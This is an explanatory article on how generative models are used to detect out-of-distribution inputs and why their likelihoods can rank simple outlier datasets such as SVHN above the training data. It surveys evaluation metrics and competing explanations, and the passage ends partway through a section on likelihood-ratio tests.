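# How evaluations of outlier detectors built on generative models can mislead

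## How do generative models detect outliers, and how are the detectors tested?

Outlier detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are called inliers, and inputs from any other are called outliers, or out-of-distribution, anomalous or novel inputs. Detecting outliers matters because an ordinary classifier returns an answer for any input. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model trained to recognize certain skin lesions that is then used in a clinic. If it receives a picture of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, it will still output one of the lesions it knows. A detector that screens inputs before they reach the classifier could send the picture to a doctor instead.

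Such a detector can be built from a generative model. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, makes the usual distinction between discriminative models, which predict a target, such as a label, from an input, and generative models, which describe the distribution of the data and can produce new samples from it. Many generative models also assign a likelihood, p(x), to any input x. A low p(x) should mean that x is unlike the training data. The approach is appealing largely because it needs no labels or examples of outliers.

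### What a likelihood measures

When an input can take only a limited set of values, a model can give each value a probability. When the input is continuous, every exact value has probability zero, so the model gives a density instead. Integrating the density over a region Ω gives the probability that the input falls in that region: P(Ω) = ∫ p(x) dx. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) points out that the density at a single point cannot be interpreted as a probability. A density can exceed 1, and it depends on the units. For example, a length spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 metres has a density of 10 everywhere in that interval, but a density of 0.01 if it is measured in millimetres. A likelihood can therefore rank inputs measured in the same units, but it does not measure how often an input will occur.

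Digital images add a complication. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, yet many models treat them as continuous. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain why this is dangerous: a continuous model can pile its density into ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers, and the likelihood then grows without limit, even on test images. The remedy is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every pixel value. Averaged over that noise, the log density of an image can never exceed the log of the total probability the model puts in the small cube around it:

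average of log q(x + u) over the noise u ≤ log Q(x), where Q(x) = ∫ q(x + u) du

The likelihood Q(x) is an actual probability, so its negative base-2 logarithm is, on average, the size in bits of the file that an ideal lossless compressor built on the model would need to store the image.

Researchers usually report this size as bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the input. Lower means more likely. For the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the divisor is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 (*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2016). One of the models that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images it had not seen, or about 10,600 bits per image, compared with 24,576 for the raw pixel values. Dividing by the number of values makes large gaps look small. If two CIFAR-10 images differ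 by only 0.1 bits per dimension, they differ by 307 bits in total, so the model's density is 2³⁰⁷ times higher at one than at the other. The figures also depend on the units, since dividing every pixel value by 256 lowers every figure by exactly 8, though the ranking stays the same.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to make the average log-likelihood of the training inputs as high as possible. This is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the true distribution and the model's. The objective has no term for outliers, so the density the model gives them is a by-product of fitting the training inputs.

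### Five families of model

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the image's exact likelihood, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. PixelCNN is the usual example.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder network that maps an image to a range of plausible compressed codes, and a decoder network that maps a code back to an image, plus some noise. The exact likelihood would require an integral over every possible code, which nobody can compute, so training maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound is the expected accuracy of the reconstruction minus a penalty for codes that deviate from a fixed prior distribution. Duarte and colleagues warn that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood can be large.

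Normalizing flows avoid the integral by using only invertible steps. A flow f carries the image x to a point z = f(x) with just as many dimensions, where the distribution is simple, typically a standard Gaussian. The likelihood follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|

The factor p_Z(f(x)) is the density at the point to which f maps x. The determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Designs such as RealNVP and Glow can compute both exactly and efficiently, which is why so many studies of likelihood use flows.

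In an energy-based model, a network gives each input x a single number, its energy E(x), and the density is exp(−E(x)) / Z. The constant Z makes the total probability equal 1, and Theis and colleagues note that it is generally difficult to compute. A detector can still rank inputs by energy alone, because Z is the same for all of them. However, the difficulty of computing Z rules out a trustworthy figure in bits per dimension.

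Diffusion models learn to remove noise by training a network to predict the noise added, in varying amounts, to each input. The training objective of one common version gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. However, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show how to turn the trained network into a deterministic flow, described by a differential equation, and recover the log-likelihood to any desired accuracy, given enough computation.

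Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a critic, are largely missing from this line of work because they have no tractable likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their experiments for that reason.

### The likelihood test

The simplest detector flags an input as an outlier when its likelihood falls below a threshold λ. Researchers trace this rule to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). At the time, companies hesitated to rely on neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of error. Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and demonstrated it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

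The modern rule, as stated in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020), counts a point as an inlier if its density exceeds λ, with λ chosen so that the inlier region holds a set share of the probability, say 95%. In practice, one computes the log-likelihoods of some inliers not used in training and sets the threshold at the fifth percentile. The false alarm rate, the share of inliers wrongly flagged, is then about 5%. A drawing in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, illustrates the hoped-for result, with high density around the training images of cars and trucks and low density around a picture of a deer.

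Why the low-density region, though? Holding 95% of the probability does not settle it. As Le Lan and Dinh observe, infinitely many regions of a bell curve contain 95% of its mass, and one of them leaves out a thin strip at the very centre and keeps both tails. Choosing the densest region takes an assumption about where outliers fall, and Bishop's was that they are spread uniformly over the input space. The argument is short. Suppose a fraction α of all inputs are outliers, with density p_out, and the rest are inliers, with density p_in. Bayes' rule gives

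P(outlier | x) = α p_out(x) / [α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x)]

If p_out is constant, only p_in(x) varies between inputs, so the probability that x is an outlier rises as p_in(x) falls. A threshold on the inlier density is then the best decision rule. Järve and colleagues extend this result to ranking. Under the same assumption, no other score orders inliers and outliers better. However, real outliers need not be uniformly distributed, and Nalisnick and colleagues found models that gave some outliers a higher likelihood than the models' own training data.

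### The standard protocol

Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a model was not trained on, so researchers use a second dataset as a stand-in. This dataset and the training dataset form a dataset pair.

1. Train the generative model on the training images of dataset A. The model sees nothing of dataset B.
2. Compute the outlier score, for instance bits per dimension, for test images from A that were not used in training. These are the inliers.
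3. Compute the same score for test images from B, resized if necessary so that they have as many pixels as those from A. These are the outliers.
4. Compare the two sets of scores, by plotting them as histograms and by reducing the comparison to a single number.

Step 2 needs unseen images because a model usually fits its training images slightly better than new ones from the same source. The CIFAR-10 model of Nalisnick and colleagues averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.464 on the test images. Testing a detector with training images would raise its score because the model had already been trained on them.

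A handful of image datasets recur in nearly all of this work.

| Dataset | What the images show | Usual format |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey |
| FashionMNIST | clothes, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, grey |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles in ten classes | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 narrower classes, among them keyboards, porcupines and skyscrapers | 32 × 32, colour |
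| SVHN | house numbers cropped from street photographs | 32 × 32, colour |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | colour, resized to suit the test |
| ImageNet | objects and animals, 1,000 classes in the common version | colour, resized to suit the test |
| TinyImageNet | 200 of the ImageNet classes | 64 × 64, colour |

The classic dataset pairs for testing detectors are FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, partly because the images in each pair are the same size. The order within a pair matters because the model is trained on only one of the two datasets. Järve and colleagues trained diffusion models on the features that a trained classifier extracts from images, rather than on pixels. The likelihood correctly ordered 87% of inlier–outlier image pairs with CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as outliers, and 73% with the roles swapped.

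Some researchers draw the outliers from the same dataset instead. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes how this choice varies between related fields. In open-set recognition, the model trains on some of a dataset's classes, and the others appear only at test time. Novelty detection is the extreme case, with a single training class. Research on out-of-distribution detection typically takes the outliers from another dataset. The methods overlap heavily, but doing well under one of these protocols doesn't show that a detector would do well under the others.

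### Turning two histograms into a number

Nearly every study reports the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of inliers wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random inlier. Ties usually count as half, as *In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet benchmarks, explains. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

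For example, a detector might use bits per dimension as its outlier score, with higher values indicating outliers. The AUROC is the fraction of outlier-inlier pairs in which the outlier scores higher. If three inliers score 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8, and two outliers score 2.4 and 3.6, there are six pairs. The outlier at 2.4 scores below every inlier, and the one at 3.6 scores above two of them, so the AUROC is 2/6, or 0.33, well below chance. Treating low values as suspicious instead would raise it to 0.67, but only someone who had already seen the outliers would know to do that.

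AUROC requires no choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it does not show whether any single threshold would work in practice. Most studies therefore also report the false positive rate at a fixed operating point of 95% true positives, often written FPR95. FPR95 can refer to two different quantities, so the reader has to be careful.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, counts inliers as the positives. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of inliers, and FPR95 is the share of outliers it also accepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use the same convention. *MorphSNN* (2026) instead counts outliers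 as the positives. Its threshold is set so that the detector flags 95% of outliers, and FPR95 is the share of inliers it wrongly flags.

The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different values. Suppose a detector scores 90 of 100 outliers above all 100 inliers, and the other ten below all of them. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of the inliers, ten outliers are accepted too, so FPR95 is 10%. If it is set to catch 95% of the outliers, it has to drop below every inlier's score, so all 100 inliers are flagged and FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC is 0.90 in either case. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that studies cite one another while switching between the two definitions without explanation, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found some that never give a definition. A table that copies other methods' FPR95 from earlier papers may therefore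 be comparing the rate of missed outliers with the rate of false alarms.

### Differences in content and differences in texture

Two image datasets can differ semantically, in what they depict, or at a low level, in texture, smoothness, colour or file processing. A class of object missing from the training data is a semantic difference. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish semantic shifts from covariate shifts, which leave the correct label unchanged, such as added noise, typed characters in place of handwritten ones, or cartoons in place of photographs. They also report that semantic outliers are commonly graded as near, if they resemble the inliers in some way, or far.

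Whether an alarm is useful depends on the kind of difference that triggered it and on the user's purpose. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no correct label for an airplane, so the input should be held back. Its label for a slightly noisy photograph of a cat can still be right, and an alarm there wastes someone's time and discards a usable prediction. Li and colleagues make the same point about scans from a new hospital, where a model that copes with the change is often preferable to one that only reports it. An engineer watching for a failing camera has the opposite need, and wants alarms for blur and noise but not for unfamiliar subjects.

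A likelihood over pixels depends on both an image's content and low-level properties such as smoothness, and the popular dataset pairs differ in both. Images of house numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in content, smoothness and colourfulness, so a detector that responds only to smoothness could get a high AUROC on that pair.

The evaluator therefore makes several choices, each of which can change the published figure even though the trained model stays the same. The evaluator picks the outlier dataset and decides which class labels count as inside the training distribution, such as whether a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 is an outlier for a model that has learned the trucks in CIFAR-10. The evaluator also chooses the score, which may be the raw likelihood or one of many corrected versions, and the data for tuning the detector's settings, which may or may not include known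 outliers. If the study uses a threshold, the evaluator sets that too.

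## Why do models give some outliers a higher likelihood than their own training data?

The debate began when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow flow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 test images, the opposite of what they expected. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST behaved the same way, averaging 1.833 on MNIST digits and 2.958 on test images of clothes.

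A gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,302 bits over the 3,072 values of a colour image, so the density at a typical SVHN house number is around 2³³⁰² times the density at a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole SVHN histogram is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images cannot account for the gap. Models trained on CelebA or ImageNet also gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than images from their own datasets.

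The effect disappears when the training and outlier datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, as outlier detection requires, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST.

Nalisnick and colleagues checked whether the reversal was specific to Glow or to how it was trained. RealNVP, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed it too. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows with different starting weights barely changed the gap. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

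Their most informative control tested whether the determinant in the change-of-variables formula was responsible. The Gaussian factor in that formula was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be for outliers, but the determinant more than made up the difference. They therefore built a constant-volume Glow, in which the determinant is the same for every image, and it still gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

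The problem persists in later and larger models. The table below gives AUROCs for the plain likelihood test, where values near 0 mean that nearly every outlier gets a higher likelihood than nearly every inlier. The figures for an ordinary normalizing flow and a diffusion model come from *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024). Those for a residual flow, a more flexible design, come from *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026). Those for a continuous flow trained by flow matching, a current method for image generators, come from *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026).

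| Inliers | Outliers | Normalizing flow | Diffusion model | Residual flow | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.105 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 | 0.635 | 0.496 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.880 | – |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.979 | – |

An explanation also has to account for the images these models generate, which look like the training data. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gives MNIST digits a higher likelihood than its own samples, yet the flow does not generate digits.

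### Smaller variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues offered an explanation of their own. They approximated log p(x) by a second-order expansion around a point and assumed that inliers and outliers both have that point as their mean. The difference in average log-likelihood is then

average over outliers − average over inliers ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_out − Σ_in)]

Here Σ_out and Σ_in are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p, which describes its curvature. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so the dataset that varies less gets the higher average log density.

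For the constant-volume Glow, if one also ignores correlations between pixels, the formula reduces to one term per colour channel:

(1 / 2σ²) · [12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²]

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in each channel, summed over all pixel positions. The a's depend on the trained weights, and σ² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian. Because squares cannot be negative, the formula predicts that SVHN, which in the paper's phrase "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, will get the higher likelihood whatever the trained weights are.

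This explanation correctly predicts which dataset in each pair gets the higher likelihood, and it is consistent with the failure of the five-model average. It also correctly predicts that ImageNet, which has the highest variance, gets a lower likelihood than both CIFAR datasets, and that the gap is larger for SVHN. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both rose.

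These assumptions are strong. The means of SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ by up to 38 grey levels in some dimensions, and an expansion around one point may not be accurate for images far from it. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that the expansion is equivalent to treating the whole model as a single Gaussian. If that Gaussian is broad, images with completely different content can be near its centre.

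*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested the variance explanation more directly by adding faint noise to SVHN's images of house numbers. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.0064 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 1.6 grey levels. It barely changed SVHN's pixel variance, which rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027 and stayed well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. If low variance per channel were the cause of SVHN's higher likelihood, the noisy images should still have had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, but Glow gave them a lower one.

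That result rules out the channel-by-channel version, at least for an ordinary Glow. The full formula is harder to rule out, because H and the covariances also cover combinations of pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the difference between them varies little, and a good model's density falls steeply as that difference grows. Noise that adds almost nothing to the total variance can still be large compared with the normal variation in these differences. In their 2025 review, Duarte and colleagues similarly argue that outliers can score higher than the training data by lying closer to the peak in low-variance directions, which dominate the likelihood.

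### Simple images need fewer bits

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity instead of an approximation. If the outliers follow a distribution Q, then

average over Q of log p(x) = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

The divergence KL(Q‖p) measures how badly the model fits the outliers. The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the outliers are in themselves, and even a perfect model of Q would have to pay it. The same identity holds for the inlier distribution P, so outliers get the higher average likelihood whenever

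KL(Q‖p) + H(Q) < KL(P‖p) + H(P)

Training can reduce KL(P‖p), but it cannot change the entropy of either data distribution. If images of house numbers have low enough entropy, the model gives them a higher average likelihood than photographs, even though it fits them worse.

Outliers can have a higher average log-likelihood than inliers even when most outlier-inlier pairs are ordered correctly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often pairs are in the wrong order. If an outlier's log-likelihood exceeds an inlier's by μ > 0 on average, and the difference has standard deviation s, then a random outlier has a higher likelihood than a random inlier with probability at least 1 − s²/μ². For example, if μ is three times s, at least 89% of pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is at most 0.11.

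Their paper contains no experiments, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the original Glow figures allow a rough calculation. A Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers, so the entropy of SVHN can be no higher than that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 on house numbers. Its misfit to them therefore adds at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. In other words, the CIFAR-10 model gives a typical house number a likelihood about 2¹⁰²⁰ times lower than the SVHN model does. The CIFAR-10 model thus contains evidence of the misfit, but the raw likelihood hides it because the difference in entropy between the two datasets is larger.

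To look for experimental support, Kim and Yoon raised the entropy of the outliers by adding Gaussian noise of increasing strength to SVHN images. They scored the noisy images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC was very low with almost no noise and close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01.

This agrees with the noise test by Lu and colleagues, and some of the effect must come from entropy. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 grey levels has an entropy of about 2.8 bits per value, so no model could average fewer bits than that on the noisy images, whereas the clean ones needed 2.389. But 2.8 is less than the 3.464 that CIFAR-10 needed. The rest has to come from the entropy of the underlying house numbers or from a growing divergence, since noise also makes the house numbers look less like anything in CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that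 their bounds do not control the divergence, so the experiment cannot show how much each term contributes.

Other results show that the divergence matters. Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow and a diffusion model on FashionMNIST and used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, as outliers. The AUROC was 0.085 for the flow and 0.952 for the diffusion model. Each dataset's entropy was the same in both tests, so the models must differ in how well they fit the outliers. A difference in entropy favors higher likelihoods for the lower-entropy dataset but doesn't guarantee them.

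### The densest point is not where the samples are

Another explanation starts from the *typical set*, which in information theory is the set of inputs whose information content, −log p(x), is close to its average, the entropy. In high-dimensional spaces, nearly all samples fall in this set, but it need not contain the point of highest density.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, makes the point concrete. At distance r from the centre the log density is

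log p(x) = −(3,072 / 2) log 2π − r²/2

The density is highest at the centre, where the distance r is 0. For a random sample, r² averages 3,072, so the log-density at the centre is 3,072 / 2 = 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample. That is 2,216 bits, or 0.72 bits per dimension.

Yet samples almost never land near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, while the density shrinks as exp(−r²/2). Their product peaks at r ≈ 55.4, and nearly all samples have a radius within about 2 of that. A likelihood test would therefore accept the centre as the most normal input, even though it is unlike the samples the distribution produces.

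*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. That image has the highest density, but samples from the Gaussian are all noisy. Similarly, the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave a uniform grey image a much higher likelihood (0.589 bits per dimension) than random pixels (15.773).

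Glow maps each image to a point under a standard Gaussian, and the image's log-likelihood is the Gaussian log-density at that point plus a log-determinant term for the change in volume. In the constant-volume Glow, SVHN's house numbers must land closer to the centre of the Gaussian than CIFAR-10's photographs do, because only the Gaussian term varies between images. In the ordinary Glow, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, so it doesn't explain SVHN's higher likelihood. It also couldn't have produced the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension if the photographs landed at typical points, since moving from a typical point to the centre gains only 0.72. An explanation based on typicality must therefore, for the ordinary Glow, use the density over images, which includes the determinant.

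The idea is harder to apply to natural images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the known concentration results cover only special families, such as log-concave distributions, whose log density has no separate peaks or valleys. It isn't obvious that natural images belong to such a family. In the Gaussian example, the log density of samples has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension. The log densities of CIFAR-10 images vary far more. When Bomatter and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images together, both the most likely and the least likely images came from CIFAR-10.

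Kamoi and Kobayashi add that outliers may fall inside the typical set when the data form separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. A flow that maps such data to a Gaussian with one peak has to stretch a continuous region across the gap between the clusters, and the density there can be too high. They showed this in just two dimensions, with training points in two clusters and outliers between them. The inliers averaged a log-likelihood of −3.25 and the outliers −4.87, a small difference for points that hardly overlapped. When the flow used a Gaussian mixture with two peaks instead, the outliers' average dropped to −40.11. Clustering cannot fully explain the high likelihoods either, because models trained on a single FashionMNIST class still gave MNIST high likelihoods.

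### Models learn how neighbouring pixels relate

The explanations so far describe when outliers can receive a higher likelihood than the training data. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) investigated what flows learn that causes this, focusing on flows built from coupling layers, such as RealNVP and Glow.

1. It splits the pixels into two groups, for instance the black and white squares of a checkerboard, and leaves one group unchanged.
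2. A neural network looks at the unchanged group and outputs a shift t and a scale s for every pixel in the other group.
3. The layer replaces each of those pixels x with (x + t) · exp(s).

The log determinant of the layer is the sum of the s values, so a large s raises the likelihood through this term. But it also magnifies x + t and moves the output away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers the likelihood. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only where x + t is close to zero, which means that −t is a good prediction of the pixel. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the network can predict half its pixels from the other half.

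With a checkerboard mask, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. A network trained only on clothes can use this similarity to fill in the hidden pixels of a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it did so about as well for MNIST as for FashionMNIST, with the largest s values in flat background areas. SVHN and MNIST contain many such areas, which would explain why models give them higher likelihoods than the more complex datasets they were trained on.

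When researchers hid the whole top or bottom half of the image in turn, they found another way that flows predict pixels. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the later layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothes could not have learned what the top of a 7 looks like, so the first layer must have stored information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it.

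If this account is right, making these shortcuts harder to use should help, and it did. When Kirichenko and colleagues forced the network's information through a narrow bottleneck, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST a lower likelihood than FashionMNIST. With CelebA as inliers, the ranking improved, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood. They also trained flows on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. With CelebA or SVHN as inliers, the AUROC was close to 1. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers, it was 0.73, which is far from reliable, but the ranking was no longer reversed. The features still had 1,792 dimensions, about half as many as the pixels, so high dimension alone cannot be the cause.

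They also proved that maximum-likelihood training does not determine how likely a model finds outliers. For any bounded density, training set and finite list of outliers, there is another density that has the same value at every training point and is as high as one likes at the outliers. To construct it, they keep the original density inside balls around the training points, small enough to hold at most half the probability in total, and move the remaining probability into an even smaller region around the outliers. Both densities give the training data the same likelihood. Which one a real model resembles depends on its architecture and on how it is trained.

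*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) provides evidence from a different kind of model. It compares an ordinary PixelCNN with a local version that predicts each pixel from just 24 nearby ones (seven in each of the three rows above and three to the left). Samples from the local model have plausible texture but depict nothing recognizable. The table gives the bits per dimension.

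| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.48 | 2.44 |

Everything the full model learned beyond those 24 pixels improved its score on CIFAR-10 by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image, and did not improve its score on SVHN. Detecting new objects requires this kind of knowledge, because it helps only with the inliers. But the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under the full model is 0.99 bits per dimension, more than seven times as large, and the local model has a similar gap. I think this is the clearest evidence on the question, because it measures both effects.

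### High density with almost no probability

None of this yet explains why a model that assigns such high likelihoods to digits never generates one. Kamkari and colleagues start from the fact that the probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume. A model can therefore have a very high density around the outliers and still almost never generate them, if the region's volume is small enough.

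Their example is a model in three dimensions made of two Gaussians far apart. The main one, which stands for the inliers, is a flat sheet, with width σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. The stray one, which stands for the outliers, is a thin thread, with width σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The stray Gaussian has a tiny share δ of the total probability. Comparing the two peaks gives

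density at the thread / density at the sheet ≈ δ · σ/ε

If δ is one in a million and ε is a billionth of σ, the model generates an outlier about once in a million samples, yet its density is 1,000 times higher at the outliers than at the inliers. Each additional direction in which the outliers are thin and the inliers are not multiplies this ratio by σ/ε again, so in thousands of dimensions the outliers can be much thicker and still have the higher density.

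Going by the Glow figures, a model can give house numbers a high likelihood while assigning them very little total probability. A model could follow the CIFAR-10 Glow on photographs but reserve 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its probability for a good model of house numbers. Each house number would then take 1,020 more bits than under the good model alone, which is the penalty calculated above. SVHN would still average about 2.389 bits per dimension, but the model would practically never generate a house number.

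Kamkari and colleagues use the term "local intrinsic dimension" for the number of directions in which the data can vary around a point. For a flow, they estimated it by counting the directions in the Gaussian space along which moving noticeably changes the image. Under a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothes but lower estimated dimensions, as the explanation requires. The explanation also accounts for why the effect is one-way. If the outliers varied in more directions than the inliers, a high density over them would add up to a high probability, and the model would generate them.

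### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Several of these accounts are compatible. The entropy identity holds for any model as long as its terms are finite, so it doesn't conflict with the others. It doesn't explain why the divergence is so small, but the work on local structure does. Most of what a model learns from photographs also helps it predict house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues regard their account as complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues. Geometry explains how a high density can coexist with a negligible probability, and the way models predict pixels from their neighbours explains why these particular outliers get a high density.

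The main disagreement is about whether inliers and outliers overlap. Kamkari and colleagues argue that the typical-set and entropy accounts assume, sometimes tacitly, that they do. They find it much more plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in which case a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN images zero density. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that the divergence would be infinite with no overlap and a perfect model, so the likelihoods seen in practice suggest that imperfect fit is part of the problem. Others consider estimation error the main cause. Kamkari and colleagues reject that too, because outliers also get higher likelihoods than the model's own samples, which by definition follow the model's distribution exactly.

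More recently, Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model and compared the rankings with the size of each image as a JPEG file, a rough measure of complexity. Simpler images consistently ranked higher. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts pixels with a transformer. It was 0.58 even for I-JEPA, which learns image features and was not designed to estimate densities. Lu and colleagues derived its score from how the features respond to small changes in the image. DINOv2, another such network, was an exception on CIFAR-10 but followed the pattern on larger ImageNet pictures.

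They then retrained three of the models on a single image, the CIFAR-10 training image that all three had ranked least likely. The new rankings of the test images correlated with the original rankings at about 0.95 for iGPT and between 0.84 and 0.89 for Glow. Both models still ranked simple images highest, although the image they were trained on was not simple. PixelCNN++ had a correlation of only 0.13 and seemed to favour images that resembled its training image in colour and texture.

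Local structure might explain part of this, since even one photograph contains about a thousand small neighbourhoods from which a model can learn that adjacent pixels are alike. It does not obviously explain why PixelCNN++ failed to learn this. Architecture cannot be the full explanation either, because before any training, Glow's ranking already correlated at 0.48 with its final ranking, while those of iGPT and PixelCNN++ were unrelated to theirs. Lu and colleagues say it is an open problem why such different networks arrive at the same ranking.

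## Would a perfectly fitted model detect outliers reliably?

Recent reference works give opposite answers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls density estimation the best possible detection method in theory and adds that estimating a density is hard in itself. Duarte and colleagues warn that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection.

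A poor AUROC is evidence of a poor model if a perfectly fitted model would detect every outlier. But if a perfect model could also miss some, the poor AUROC may reflect only the choice of likelihood as the score.

### The best score is a ratio of two densities

Suppose someone knew the outlier density p_out as well as the inlier density p_in. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the best test in that case. Among all tests with the same false alarm rate, the one that catches the most outliers flags an input when the ratio

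r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

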